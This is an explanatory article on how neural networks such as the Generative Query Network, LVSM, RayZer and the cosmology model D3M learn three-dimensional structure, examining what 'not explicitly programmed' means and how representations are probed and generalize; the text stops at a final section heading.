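# Neural networks that learn three-dimensional models of their surroundings, and what this shows about learned representations

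## What it means to learn a three-dimensional model without being given one

A neural network is a computer program that gets its abilities from examples. Programmers decide how numbers flow through it, but a training procedure sets the many adjustable numbers that determine its output. Over the past decade, researchers have built networks that receive flat pictures of a place and produce the picture a camera would take from another position there, a task known as novel view synthesis. To do this well, a network must correctly show which objects stand in front of others and what comes into view when the camera moves. Several well-known systems learned to do this from examples, without programmers specifying any of these relationships.

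The Generative Query Network, which Eslami, Rezende and colleagues presented in *Neural scene representation and rendering*, learned to draw simple rooms from new angles. D3M, which simulates how gravity gathers matter in the universe, stayed accurate in universes unlike those it had trained on. Genie, a family of video models from Google DeepMind, generates landscapes that a user can walk through. The claim that nobody programmed these results in can mean several different things, and how surprising or trustworthy each system is depends on which of them is true.

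### Training and representation

Suppose a network has to predict a view of a kitchen. Its input is two photographs of the kitchen and the camera pose (the camera's position and direction) for a third photograph, which the training procedure withholds. The network passes this input through a series of layers and outputs a picture. The training procedure then computes the error between that picture and the third photograph, for instance the average squared difference between corresponding pixels.

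The adjustment comes next. For every adjustable number, or weight, the procedure works out the gradient: how the error E would change if that weight w went up slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error,

new w = old w − step size × ∂E/∂w,

and starts again with another scene. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to "knobs" and put their number in a typical system of the time at hundreds of millions. At no point in this loop does anyone tell the network how far away the kitchen table is. The missing photograph serves as the answer, so the training needs no human labels.

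As the network processes the two photographs, each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. A representation is a set of activations that the network computes from its input and passes to later stages. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change from one kitchen to the next. What the network has learned about kitchens in general must therefore be stored in the weights, and anything it has inferred about this particular kitchen must be in the activations.

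Researchers disagree about how strictly to define "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews the term's meanings in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In the loosest sense, anything inside a system that varies reliably with depth represents depth. A stricter definition requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, or to be in a format that later stages could use. The strictest requires that the system actually use it. The paper's example of an unusable format is the retina's output, which contains the identity of the object in view but needs much more processing by the brain before that identity is easy to read off. Similarly, the two photographs of the kitchen already represent the table's distance in the loosest sense, since a competent geometer could calculate it from them. Finding depth information in a network therefore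 shows little unless one also specifies its form.

### Explicit and implicit models

An explicit 3D model is a stored description of space that software can read directly to look up what lies at a given spot. It may be a cloud of points with coordinates, a mesh of surfaces, or a set of 3D Gaussians, which are fuzzy colored blobs that each have a position, a shape and an opacity. An implicit 3D model is information about spatial structure that a network holds in its activations or weights, without any coordinates laid out by a designer. A few hundred or a few thousand numbers may encode the fact that the table stands left of the window, but someone must discover how the network encodes such facts before they can read it.

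Computer graphics also uses the word "implicit", but in a conflicting sense. The survey *Recent Advances and Trends in Learning-based 3D Representations* (2026) classes methods that draw scenes with Gaussians as "continuous implicit fields", in contrast to meshes and point clouds. In *The Less You Depend, The More You Learn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call both Gaussians and neural radiance fields (NeRFs) explicit. A NeRF is a function, fitted to one scene, that returns a color and a density for any point in space. Wang and colleagues' usage is more helpful for asking what a network has learned, because a designer who chooses a NeRF or a set of Gaussians has already decided that the scene has three dimensions.

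### Why predicting pictures can reward learning depth

A passenger in a train sees the fence posts race past while the hills hardly move. This is parallax, and for a simple camera it has an exact form. Take a point at depth Z in front of the camera and at a distance X to the side. Its image falls at fX/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels. Slide the camera sideways by a distance b, the baseline. The point now lies X − b to the side, and its image falls at f(X − b)/Z. Subtract the one from the other and X drops out, which leaves the shift, or disparity:

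disparity = focal length × baseline / depth.

With a focal length of 500 pixels and a baseline of 0.1 m, a point 2 m away shifts by 500 × 0.1 / 2 = 25 pixels, and a point 5 m away shifts by 10 pixels.

Suppose a network has to predict the picture from the second position. If it moves everything by the same amount, say a compromise of 17.5 pixels, it puts both points 7.5 pixels out of place. The error rises wherever a misplaced point differs in color from what is really there, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Activations that distinguish near from far would reduce it, so training pushes the network toward representing depth even though it is never asked to predict depth.

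But a network can predict well without storing depth itself. The formula requires only the ratio f/Z, the number of pixels a point shifts for each meter the camera moves, which is 250 for the near point and 100 for the far one. A network could carry that ratio, or a set of numbers from which a later layer produces the right shift, and never compute a distance. Pictures alone also can't determine the scale of a scene. If the depth and the baseline both double, the near point still moves by 25 pixels, which is why film-makers can pass off a model village as a real one.

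These objections may be minor, since anyone who knows the focal length and the baseline can convert a shift into a distance. A more serious difficulty is that a system can predict views without any depth information. Levoy and Hanrahan (1996), in *Light Field Rendering*, treated every photograph as a slice through a four-dimensional function that gives the light traveling along each line through empty space. Their method produces a new view, which is another slice, by blending rays from the stored pictures. It uses no depth values and matches no points between images, but it needs hundreds or thousands of photographs. Chai, Tong and colleagues, in *Plenoptic Sampling*, later worked out how the number of images needed for a clean result falls as a system has more information about the depths in a scene.

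Because of that trade-off, a network that sees only two or three pictures of a room cannot produce new views just by blending them, which makes it much more plausible that it computes something like depth. But unlike Levoy and Hanrahan's method, the network has also learned how rooms tend to look, so it can fill in a likely wall without computing where the wall is.

### Three meanings of "not explicitly programmed"

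Human Progress, in *DeepMind thinks its new model presents a stepping stone toward AGI*, passed on the company's statement that its researchers "didn't explicitly program" the ability of Genie 3, the 2025 version, to remember what it had generated. A reader could take such a statement in three ways:

- The system contains no 3D data structure. No part of it stores points, surfaces or volumes with coordinates.
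- The training used no 3D labels. Nobody supplied depths, shapes or positions for the network to match.
- The designers neither intended nor expected the ability.

Four systems for novel view synthesis show that whether a system has a 3D data structure is independent of whether it learned from 3D labels. MVSplat predicts a scene made of 3D Gaussians and learns from photographs with known camera poses. RayZer and E-RayZer, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare in *IRIS*, both learn from photographs alone, but only E-RayZer builds Gaussians. The system in *LagerNVS* (2026) also has no explicit 3D model, but its encoder, the part that reads the photographs, started from a network already trained on 3D annotations. Its spatial ability therefore owes a lot to labels, although they don't appear in its data structures.

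| System | Explicit 3D model inside | 3D information supplied in training |
|---|---|---|
| MVSplat | 3D Gaussians | Camera poses |
| E-RayZer | 3D Gaussians | None |
| *LagerNVS* | None | 3D annotations, in earlier training of the encoder |
| RayZer | None | None |

Camera poses don't describe the shape of a scene, and many researchers do not count them as labels. Wang and colleagues, however, consider them an indirect form of 3D knowledge, because in real datasets they usually come from software that reconstructs geometry. By that standard, the Generative Query Network, which received the camera's viewpoint with every picture, had more help than the phrase "without human labels" suggests.

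Intention is harder to establish than the other two because it concerns people rather than files. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) call the consistency of Genie 3's worlds "an emergent capability" and contrast it with NeRFs and Gaussians, which need an explicit 3D representation. They therefore use "emergent" to mean that no 3D data structure produces the consistency. They can hardly mean that it was an accident, because they also write that generated worlds have to stay consistent to be immersive. D3M's designers, by contrast, gave it three-dimensional data from the start, and the surprise was how far its accuracy extended.

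### What designers always supply

What a network learns about space depends partly on its designers, who choose the data, architecture, training goal and input format. Each choice makes some things easier to learn than others, an effect usually called inductive bias.

The most obvious source of three-dimensional information is the data. Photographs of a motionless room taken from several positions contain parallax, which a set of unrelated snapshots lacks. The network's architecture can also supply geometry. The network that Li and colleagues propose stores no 3D objects, but to draw a pixel it samples 64 points along the line of sight and looks up where each would appear in the supplied photographs. Its designers built in the rules of projection and left the network to learn the contents of the room.

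The effect of the training goal is harder to guess. In *Less Decoder is More Encoder*, Kaashyap, Anthony and colleagues (2026) varied what their network had to predict about an unseen view, from features close to raw pixels to more abstract features that another vision network had computed. The pixel-like features were easier to predict, but the network learned geometry better when it was trained to predict the abstract ones.

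RayZer has neither a 3D data structure nor 3D labels, but it still gets spatial information from the order of its input photographs, because a sequence provides clues about how the camera moved. It does well when the photographs are in sequence and, in Li and colleagues' comparison, poorly when they are unordered.

The value of building 3D structure into a network depends on how much training data there is. Wang and colleagues compared NoPoSplat, which builds Gaussians, with PT-LVSM, which has no built-in scene structure. Both networks received the same information about camera poses. Their predicted pictures were scored by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how close a picture is to the real one. After training on 1,202 scenes, NoPoSplat led by 25.09 to 20.80 decibels. After 66,033 scenes, PT-LVSM led by 26.00 to 25.46. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods which depend less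 on supplied 3D knowledge learn more from added data. The results show that trend clearly, but it is less clear that PT-LVSM overtook NoPoSplat, because NoPoSplat still led by 0.854 to 0.825 on a second measure, structural similarity. Both measures also score only the pictures, which are weak evidence of how well a network has captured the scene's geometry.

### Four claims of rising strength

When someone says that a network has learned a three-dimensional model, they may be claiming any of the following.

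1. Consistency: the outputs are spatially consistent, so that views from different positions fit together as views of one place. This does not guarantee readability, because a network can produce convincing views by blending and filling in.
2. Readability: a probe, which is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a frozen network's activations, can recover spatial structure such as depth. This does not guarantee use, because information can sit in the activations while no later stage draws on it.
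3. Use: the network relies on that structure, so that changing it on purpose changes the output in the way one would predict. This does not guarantee generalization, because a mechanism can work on the kinds of scene that shaped it and on no others.
4. Generalization: the structure still holds out-of-distribution, on inputs that differ from the training data in ways those data did not cover.

A network's accuracy at predicting new views can be a poor guide to how useful its encoder is for recovering geometry. Kaashyap and colleagues studied a network with an encoder, which turns the supplied views into numbers describing the scene, and a decoder, which predicts a new view from those numbers. They trained versions that differed only in how far patches of the predicted view could exchange information inside the decoder, from not at all to across the whole view. As the patches exchanged more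 information, the predictions became more accurate, but the encoder's numbers became less useful for matching points between views or estimating camera poses. They suggest that when the decoder can fill in a patch from its neighbors, the encoder can be less precise. Some of the missing geometry may have moved into the decoder, but they did not look for it there.

RayZer raises a similar worry because it has to estimate the camera poses itself. Li and colleagues point out that these estimates only need to work with RayZer's own renderer, so they may produce good pictures without corresponding to any physical camera. E-RayZer's cameras are more realistic, but its pictures are slightly worse.

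Baker and colleagues give a spatial example of the difference between information that can be read from a network and information the network uses. A simple probe can recover an object's pose from the middle layers of a network trained only to name objects, even though the correct answer is "chair" whichever way the chair faces. Probing cannot show whether the network uses the pose. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which adopts criteria from the philosopher Harding, proposes a causal test of use, in which the information is removed from the activations to see whether the network gets worse at its task.

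*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) probed Fast3R, a network trained directly to output 3D points, and WAN2.1-14B, a video generator that had no 3D training data. On videos of single objects from a collection that Fast3R had trained on, Fast3R's features gave a smaller error in locating points than WAN2.1-14B's, 0.262 against 0.284. On large, cluttered scenes from a collection that Fast3R had not trained on, its features gave the larger error, 1.379 against 1.051. The second collection is harder for both networks, so the rise in error alone is weak evidence about generalization, but the change in which network did better suggests that part of Fast3R's advantage came from familiar data. This does not show that the video generator generalizes, since its vast training footage may well have included similar places.

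*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) offers one possible reason for such failures. It hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to split a single piece of knowledge into separate fragments and entangle them with unrelated ones. A network with fragmented knowledge might use one mechanism to shift near things more than far things in kitchens and another to do so in corridors, and have no mechanism that works in a forest.

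## How the Generative Query Network redraws a room from a few pictures

DeepMind's Generative Query Network (GQN) appeared in *Science* in June 2018. It handled only simple computer-generated scenes, but Eslami and colleagues reported its failures as well as its successes in a long supplement. That makes it a good case for asking which of the four claims (consistency, readability, use and generalization) the evidence supports.

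### From pictures to a representation

The GQN has two parts that are trained together. A representation network turns the supplied pictures of a scene into a set of numbers, r. A generation network then draws the scene from a new position, the query viewpoint. It receives r and the coordinates of that viewpoint, but not the pictures.

Every supplied picture comes with its camera pose as five numbers: three for position, one for the compass direction the camera faces and one for its tilt. The GQN replaces each angle with its sine and cosine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree count as neighbors, which brings the total to seven. For each picture, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over an image) combines the pixels and the pose into a set of numbers. The GQN then adds these sets together, entry by entry:

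r = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M,

where M is the number of pictures. Because of the addition, the order of the pictures makes no difference, and the GQN can accept as many as a user has. Training must also find a way of encoding each picture that still makes sense after the others join it. Eslami and colleagues suggest that the network might turn every picture into a top-down map of the room, so that adding the maps builds up evidence about where things stand. They offer this as a possibility and did not show that it happens. Performance stopped improving beyond about 30 pictures.

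### Drawing the queried view

A few pictures often leave part of a room hidden. If a large box blocks the view of a corner, many different pictures of that corner are plausible, and a network that had to give a single answer would tend to blur them together. The GQN instead assigns a probability density to every possible picture x:

g(x | v, r) = ∫ g(x, z | v, r) dz.

Here v is the query viewpoint, and z is a set of random numbers, called latent variables, that determine whatever v and r do not, such as the color of a hidden ball. The integral adds up the density of x over all possible values of z.

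The generation network draws a picture in 12 steps. At each step it picks some of the numbers in z at random from a bell curve, whose center and width depend on v, r and the earlier steps, and uses them to update a sketch. After the last step it converts the sketch into pixel colors. Repeating the process with new random numbers gives another picture. The pictures hardly differ if r determines what is in the room, but if an object is hidden, they show complete objects in varying positions and colors.

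Ideally, training would raise the density g for the real picture, but computing g requires an integral over too many possible values of z. Eslami and colleagues used a standard workaround, the variational method. During training only, an additional network receives the real picture and outputs values of z that could have produced it. Training then minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the error in the picture that the generation network draws from these values. The second measures how far they depart from the values the generation network would have produced without the real picture. This second term penalizes passing information about the real picture through z, which encourages the network to put information about the room into r. On average, the sum is never smaller than the negative logarithm of g, so minimizing it lowers an upper bound on the quantity the designers wanted to reduce.

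Training took a couple of months and pushed the available hardware to its limits, Eslami said in Axios' *An AI learns to predict a scene from just one image*.

### Rooms, mazes and a robot arm

The main experiments used square rooms containing one to three objects. A program picked each object's shape from seven options and varied its color, size and position, along with the walls, floor and light. The dataset covered 2 million rooms, and the team held back a tenth of them for testing. Each room had only a few pictures, fewer than five according to the article and five according to the supplement.

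In rooms held back from training, the network often needed only one picture to produce drawings that were "mostly indistinguishable from ground truth", with correct perspective and shadows. It had not just memorized the training rooms, since it did about as well on the held-back ones. The representation r could be as small as 256 numbers, whereas a 64 × 64 pixel picture with three color values per pixel contains 12,288.

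The mazes were harder, because any one picture shows only a small part of the layout. Eslami and colleagues measured the GQN's uncertainty at each spot in a maze as the expected change in its latent variables after a new picture taken there. After about five pictures, the uncertainty almost entirely disappeared. They also trained a separate generation network to draw the maze from above using r, without letting this training change r. Its maps were accurate, and its errors were often at the points where corridors meet rooms. This is good evidence that the maze's layout can be read from r, although the map-drawing network was powerful and may have assembled much of the map itself.

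For the robot arm, the team trained a GQN on pictures of a simulated arm and then fixed its weights. A separate controller, which took r as its input, learned by trial and error to reach for a colored ball. It needed roughly a quarter as many interactions to reach its final performance as a controller that learned from raw pixels. That count excludes the GQN's training, which used 4 million arrangements of the arm and ball with 20 pictures each. So the result shows that r is a convenient input for control, but not that the whole procedure needs less data. With some settings the pixel-based controller ended up slightly better, which Eslami and colleagues attribute to task-specific details that r might have lost.

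The researchers also compared the GQN with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder's training doesn't reward it for relating two views of one room. When the researchers plotted the two networks' representations, the autoencoder's mostly grouped pictures by the angle of the walls, while the GQN's grouped pictures of the same room together, even from very different viewpoints. Both networks trained on the same rooms, so this difference seems to come from training the GQN to predict a different view.

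In an experiment called "scene algebra", Eslami and colleagues took r for a room with a red sphere, subtracted r for a blue sphere and added r for a blue cylinder. The generation network drew a red cylinder from the result. This bears on the third claim, use, because the team deliberately changed the representation and the drawing changed as they had predicted. But the method failed when they added several objects together, when the objects differed in size, and when both the viewpoints and the objects' positions differed. In a related test, a GQN trained on red objects and on spheres, but never on a red sphere, could draw one, though in roughly 30% to 50% of samples it drew a red cylinder instead.

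### Did the network have to encode the objects?

Eslami and colleagues claim that the GQN can succeed only by encoding in r the number of objects, their positions and colors, the colors of the walls and the position of the light. A sound argument supports this claim. The query viewpoint contains no information about what is in the room, and outside training the network picks z without access to the real picture. If the network reliably draws the contents of many different rooms correctly, such as a green cone in the corner of one, the information about those contents must have come through r.

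But this shows only that r contains the information, which is the loosest sense of "represent", not that r is a compact description of objects. The supplement describes several designs for the representation network, and the team used one called the "tower" unless they noted otherwise, because it learned fastest. The tower's r is a 16 × 16 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 65,536 in total. Five pictures contain 61,440 numbers, so the tower's r is large enough in principle to hold all five almost unchanged, and the generation network could work out the geometry afterwards. Adding r₁, r₂ and so on together would make that awkward, but the size of r does not rule it out.

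The case for a compact description is much stronger for the "pool" design, which averages the grid down to 256 numbers. The team also used this design for most of their analysis, including the comparison with the autoencoder. They varied one property at a time, such as an object's color, and checked whether r changed in a similar way whatever else was in the room. In the pool design it did so for every property they tested, though to varying degrees, while in the tower it did so for none. Turning the tower's viewpoint by about 40 degrees changed r as much as shuffling all the objects in the room. No tested network therefore combined the tower's pictures with the pool's tidy representation.

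The claim about the light is also too specific. The network can infer the light's position only from effects such as shadows. The drawings could be just as good if r recorded the direction and length of each shadow instead, much as a network can shift pixels correctly without storing a distance.

The GQN's failures on unfamiliar scenes give a better idea of what it learned. Given five pictures of a half-cylinder, a shape absent from training, it drew the object correctly from new angles. Given only one, it drew inconsistent shapes from viewpoints far from the original, although one picture was enough for an ordinary cylinder. It had few problems with a low wall but failed on a wall taller than any object in the training data, often drawing two short walls, offset so that they line up as a single tall wall when viewed from the right angle. This suggests it had found an arrangement of familiar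 things that matched some of the views but not the real shape.

The team also tested rooms with more than three objects, the maximum in training. The tower design handled seven, while the pool design was mostly accurate with four and failed with seven. The pool design therefore generalized worse in this test despite its more orderly representation, though the supplement provides example pictures rather than scores. Eslami and colleagues think the pool design ties properties to objects in a way that assumes a maximum number of objects.

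The GQN's developers acknowledge that people can't directly interpret its representations. They used only synthetic scenes, partly to keep the analysis controlled and partly because suitable real data and powerful enough hardware weren't available. The simulator also provided perfect camera poses, which real photographs don't come with. Axios quoted the computer scientist Matthias Zwicker, who called the network's grasp of scene structure the "most fascinating" part of the work but thought it unclear how close the approach could come to understanding complex real environments.

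### Neural radiance fields: geometry as part of the method

Neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which Mildenhall and colleagues introduced in 2020, did work on real photographs, and they did so by building in the geometry that the GQN had to learn. To color one pixel, the method uses the camera pose to calculate the line of sight through that pixel. It picks points along the line and evaluates a neural network at each one, which gives a color c and a density σ. A fixed formula then combines them:

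pixel color = Σ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ, with αᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢ δᵢ).

Here δᵢ is the spacing between points, αᵢ is the opacity of the i-th stretch of the line, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of that stretch, which is the product (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)⋯(1 − αᵢ₋₁). Suppose the line passes through thin smoke with an opacity of 0.2 and then meets a curtain with an opacity of 0.9. The pixel takes 0.2 of its color from the smoke and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from the curtain, which leaves 0.08 for whatever is behind. The formula itself makes near things hide far things, so the network only has to learn where the smoke and the curtain are.

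A NeRF also differs from the GQN in that its weights store one particular room, not rooms in general, so another room requires another round of training. According to *LagerNVS*, fitting a NeRF or a set of Gaussians in this way overfits unless hundreds of views are available. The method also needs accurate camera poses, and *Recent Advances and Trends in Learning-based 3D Representations* notes that the software that usually supplies them can fail where surfaces lack texture or the photographs do not overlap.

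### Removing the 3D structure

Researchers next trained networks to produce NeRFs or Gaussians for a new scene from a few photographs, without retraining. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *LVSM*, then asked whether such networks need the 3D structure. Their Large View Synthesis Model stores no points or surfaces and uses no formula for combining colors along a line.

LVSM keeps the camera pose, but in an unusual form. For every pixel, it receives six numbers that describe the line of sight: the direction d and the cross product o × d, where o is the camera's position. The network is a transformer, which cuts the photographs into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. For the view it has to draw, it receives the lines of sight without colors and outputs the colors, and no part of the program calculates where two lines meet.

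Jin and colleagues tested LVSM on RealEstate10K, a collection of video clips of homes and their surroundings. It scored 29.67 decibels, against 28.10 for GS-LRM, the best earlier method, which builds Gaussians. A gain of 10 decibels cuts the squared error to a tenth, so LVSM's squared error was about 30% lower. On a set of scanned household objects, LVSM scored 32.36 decibels and GS-LRM scored 30.52.

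Those scores belong to a version that goes straight from the photographs to the new view and repeats the whole computation for each view. It forms no description of the room before a view is requested, so it is hard to say that it has a model of the room. A second version first compresses the photographs into a fixed set of numbers, as the GQN does, and it scored 28.58 on RealEstate10K. It got worse when Jin and colleagues moved layers from the drawing part to the compressing part, and they suspected that using an intermediate representation at all hurts performance. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling View Synthesis Transformers*, dispute this, attributing the earlier result to poor design choices and to comparisons between networks with unequal training budgets. Their own version with a separate encoder did better for a given amount of computation.

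LVSM can often draw new views from a single photograph, even though it was trained on several at a time. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that it understands depth and does more than interpolate between pictures. This is reasonable evidence, since one photograph leaves nothing to interpolate between. But in *From Rays to Projections*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that LVSM's pictures degraded severely when they moved and rotated the coordinate system. The correct picture should have stayed the same, because the room and all the cameras kept the same relation to one another.

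The six numbers cause this because o × d changes by a different amount for each pixel when the origin moves, so the network receives inputs unlike those in its training data. LVSM had evidently learned to work with the kinds of coordinates it was trained on, but not that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Wu and colleagues' remedy puts some geometry back. A separate network estimates depths, ordinary graphics software projects the resulting points into the new view, and the main network turns this rough picture into a finished one.

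### Doing without camera poses

LVSM still needs someone to supply the camera poses. *RayZer* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement by estimating a pose for every photograph of a scene. It divides the photographs into two groups, builds its scene representation from the first group only, and redraws the second group using their estimated poses. The error in the redrawn pictures trains the whole system, including the part that estimates poses.

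RayZer beat LVSM on two collections of real video but lost to it on Objaverse, a collection of computer-generated objects. Jiang and colleagues suspect that LVSM does worse on real video because software estimates the poses it is given there, and those estimates contain errors, whereas the Objaverse poses are exact. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with UP-LVSM, their own network that learns without poses. As with PT-LVSM, the result depended on the amount of training data. With 1,202 training scenes, UP-LVSM scored 21.03 decibels and LVSM scored 25.67. With 66,033 scenes, UP-LVSM scored 28.82 and LVSM scored 27.60.

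The table compares each system with a rival under the same test conditions. Conditions differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| System | 3D help that remains | Test data | Score (dB) | Rival's score (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVSM | Camera poses, as lines of sight | RealEstate10K | 29.67 | 28.10 (GS-LRM) |
| RayZer | Line-of-sight format, video order | DL3DV | 24.36 | 23.69 (LVSM) |
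| RayZer | Line-of-sight format, video order | RealEstate10K | 27.48 | 27.00 (LVSM) |
| RayZer | Line-of-sight format, video order | Objaverse | 31.52 | 32.34 (LVSM) |
| UP-LVSM | Line-of-sight format | RealEstate10K | 28.82 | 27.60 (LVSM) |
| UP-LVSM | Line-of-sight format | Objaverse | 26.12 | 30.22 (LVSM) |

RayZer still relies on some help. Its score on DL3DV fell from 24.36 to 22.73 when Jiang and colleagues stopped converting its estimated poses into lines of sight, and to 20.56 when they shuffled the training photographs out of video order.

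Researchers test these systems differently. LVSM receives the coordinates of the view it must draw, but RayZer has no shared coordinate system in which to receive them, so in tests it estimates the camera pose from the photograph it is supposed to predict. Jiang and colleagues point out that this photograph does not contribute to the scene representation, and that a pose holds too little information to encode a picture. Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann (2025), in *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable*, argue that the pose can still encode instructions for blending the supplied photographs.

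Mitchel and colleagues tested whether RayZer's estimated poses really describe camera movement. If they do, poses from a video of one room should produce the same movement in another room, but RayZer's did not. Because no code was available, the team wrote their own copy of RayZer, which RayZer's creators confirmed was faithful.

Their alternative, XFactor, initially trains on pairs of pictures, with one supplied and one to predict, so it can't blend several supplied pictures. It has no built-in geometry, not even the line-of-sight format, and its poses do transfer between scenes. When the team gave both parts of the network one additional picture during training, its score for reproducing a camera path in a different RealEstate10K scene dropped from 47.2 to 7.2 out of 100. Yet the score for reading camera poses from the network's activations with a probe, which was supposed to indicate this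 ability, fell only from 54.8 to 47.4.

This objection is serious for RayZer but less so for UP-LVSM. Wang and colleagues used scenes with known poses, 1.8% of their training data, to fit a linear conversion from real camera poses to the poses the network uses. A user could then specify the view in ordinary coordinates, and UP-LVSM still scored 28.41 on RealEstate10K. So its advantage over LVSM on that dataset does not depend on access to the target photograph.

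### Putting some geometry back

*E-RayZer* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) returned to Gaussians, restoring part of what other researchers had removed. Its camera pose estimates are comparable to those of VGGT, a network trained on 3D annotations.

LagerNVS, whose encoder started from VGGT's weights, scored 31.39 decibels on RealEstate10K, where LVSM had scored 29.67. Some of that gain comes from a better arrangement of encoder and decoder, but *LagerNVS* also reports that starting from VGGT worked much better than starting from a strong general-purpose vision network. This counts against the view that 3D knowledge only gets in the way once data are plentiful. More plausibly, rigid 3D data structures and noisy pose labels can limit a network, but 3D knowledge can still help if training is free to adjust it.

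Networks that work without supplied poses have also kept improving. *LVSPM* (2026) reports 25.77 decibels from 16 photographs on DL3DV-10K, ahead of the 24.80 scored by DepthSplat, which is given the poses. With 256 photographs spread over a much larger area, LVSPM's score fell to 22.09.

Unlike the GQN, LVSM and most of its successors do not use the random numbers z. They produce a single image for each view, which is blurry where the photographs don't show what is there. *From Feed-Forward to Flow* (2026) describes a version of LVSM that starts from random noise and can therefore produce one of the possible views. With few photographs, its images are sharper and more realistic than LVSM's, but they score 1.7 to 1.8 decibels lower, and some of the added detail does not match the real view.

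## How a network trained to simulate the universe handled cosmologies it had not seen

The Deep Density Displacement Model, or D3M, works with three-dimensional data from the start, unlike the networks that redraw rooms. In *Learning to Predict the Cosmological Structure Formation*, He, Li and colleagues (2018) trained D3M on simulated universes that all had the same share of matter and strength of early density ripples. It then predicted universes in which those quantities were very different.

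*PNAS* published the work in June 2019. In the Simons Foundation's press release, *The First AI Simulation of the Universe Is Fast and Accurate* (2019), co-author Shirley Ho compared the result to teaching software with pictures of cats and dogs and finding that it could recognize elephants. "Nobody knows how it does this," Ho said. Seven years later it looks much less mysterious, because part of the explanation was already in the paper and researchers have since learned more from similar networks.

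### Correcting a straight-line guess

Cosmologists usually use N-body simulations to study how structure forms in the universe. A computer starts with a box of particles spread almost evenly and calculates the gravitational pull on each one over thousands of small time steps as the simulated universe expands. Regions with slightly more matter than average attract still more. After billions of simulated years, the particles have gathered into clusters and filaments, with nearly empty voids between them. A full simulation can take hundreds of hours of computing.

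D3M skips the steps in between and predicts only where the particles end up. It handles 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 particles in a box 600 million light-years across. Each particle starts at a point q on a regular grid and is now at

x = q + Ψ(q),

where Ψ, the displacement field, gives every particle an arrow from its grid point to its final position.

D3M's input is a rough version of that field called the Zel'dovich approximation, which moves each particle in a straight line along its initial displacement. This works well where matter stays nearly uniform, but it fails around a growing cluster because it carries infalling particles out the other side when gravity should hold them there. D3M's target is the displacement field that FastPM, a fast N-body program, calculates from the same starting conditions.

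The team trained the network on displacements because different displacement fields can produce the same density once streams of matter cross. When they used density for both input and target, the results were not comparable.

D3M is a three-dimensional version of the U-Net, a design first used on medical images. It treats the displacement field as a three-dimensional image in which each grid point holds the x, y and z components of the displacement, much as a pixel holds red, green and blue values. Its convolutional filters are three points wide in each direction. The network halves the resolution twice, so that later filters cover a larger region, and then doubles it twice. At each doubling, it also brings back the finer activations from before the halving, which preserves small details. The network has about 8.4 million weights.

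This architecture builds in some physics. D3M applies the same filters throughout the box, so it does not have to learn that gravity works the same way everywhere. Opposite faces of the box also connect, as they do in the simulations, where a particle that leaves on the right returns on the left. According to He and colleagues, connecting the faces sped up training and improved the results.

Training minimizes the mean squared error in the displacements,

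loss = (1/N) Σ |Ψ̂ᵢ − Ψᵢ|²,

where N is the number of particles, Ψ̂ᵢ is the predicted arrow for particle i, and Ψᵢ is FastPM's. He and colleagues show that this single number penalizes two kinds of mistake at every length scale: structure of the wrong strength and structure in the wrong place.

The dataset contained 10,000 simulated universes, of which 8,000 were used for training and 1,000 for the final test. The universes started with different random ripples but had the same primordial amplitude and matter density. The primordial amplitude A_s, which measures the strength of those early ripples, was 2.142 × 10⁻⁹. The matter density Ω_m, the fraction of the universe's energy today that is matter, was 0.3089.

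### Results in familiar and unfamiliar universes

For comparison, the team used second-order Lagrangian perturbation theory (2LPT), a fast and widely used method that adds a quadratic correction to each particle's straight path. In test universes with the same settings as the training data, D3M's displacements were off by 2.8% on average and 2LPT's by 9.3%. The team then changed one setting at a time and simulated 1,000 new universes for each value, without retraining D3M.

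| Test universes | D3M displacement error | 2LPT displacement error | D3M three-point error | 2LPT three-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings as training | 2.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| A_s × 1.8 | 3.9% | 15.5% | 3.9% | 24.3% |
| A_s × 0.2 | 3.6% | 6.3% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Ω_m = 0.5 | 3.8% | 15.2% | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Ω_m = 0.1 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The three-point error concerns how the densities at three locations vary together. The Zel'dovich input contains little structure of this kind, so D3M has to create it.

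D3M beat 2LPT in every row, even though it had trained on a single pair of settings. But 2LPT's error is also a rough guide to how hard each universe is to predict, since 2LPT involves no training. When A_s fell to a fifth of its usual value, 2LPT's displacement error dropped from 9.3% to 6.3%, while D3M's rose from 2.8% to 3.6%. D3M had therefore become worse at an easier problem, at least relative to the size of the displacements. It also lost nearly all of its lead on three-point error. Unfamiliar settings did make D3M less accurate, but only slightly.

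The paper's detailed figures also suggest that D3M had absorbed a little of the particular amount of clustering in its training data along with a more general rule. At wavelengths of about 60 million light-years, its displacements were 1% too small in familiar universes. They were 3% too small with the higher A_s and 2% too small with the higher Ω_m, where gravity had gathered matter more strongly. They were 1% too large with the lower A_s and 2% too large with the lower Ω_m. In all four cases, the error shifted toward the universes D3M had trained on.

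### What the press release left out

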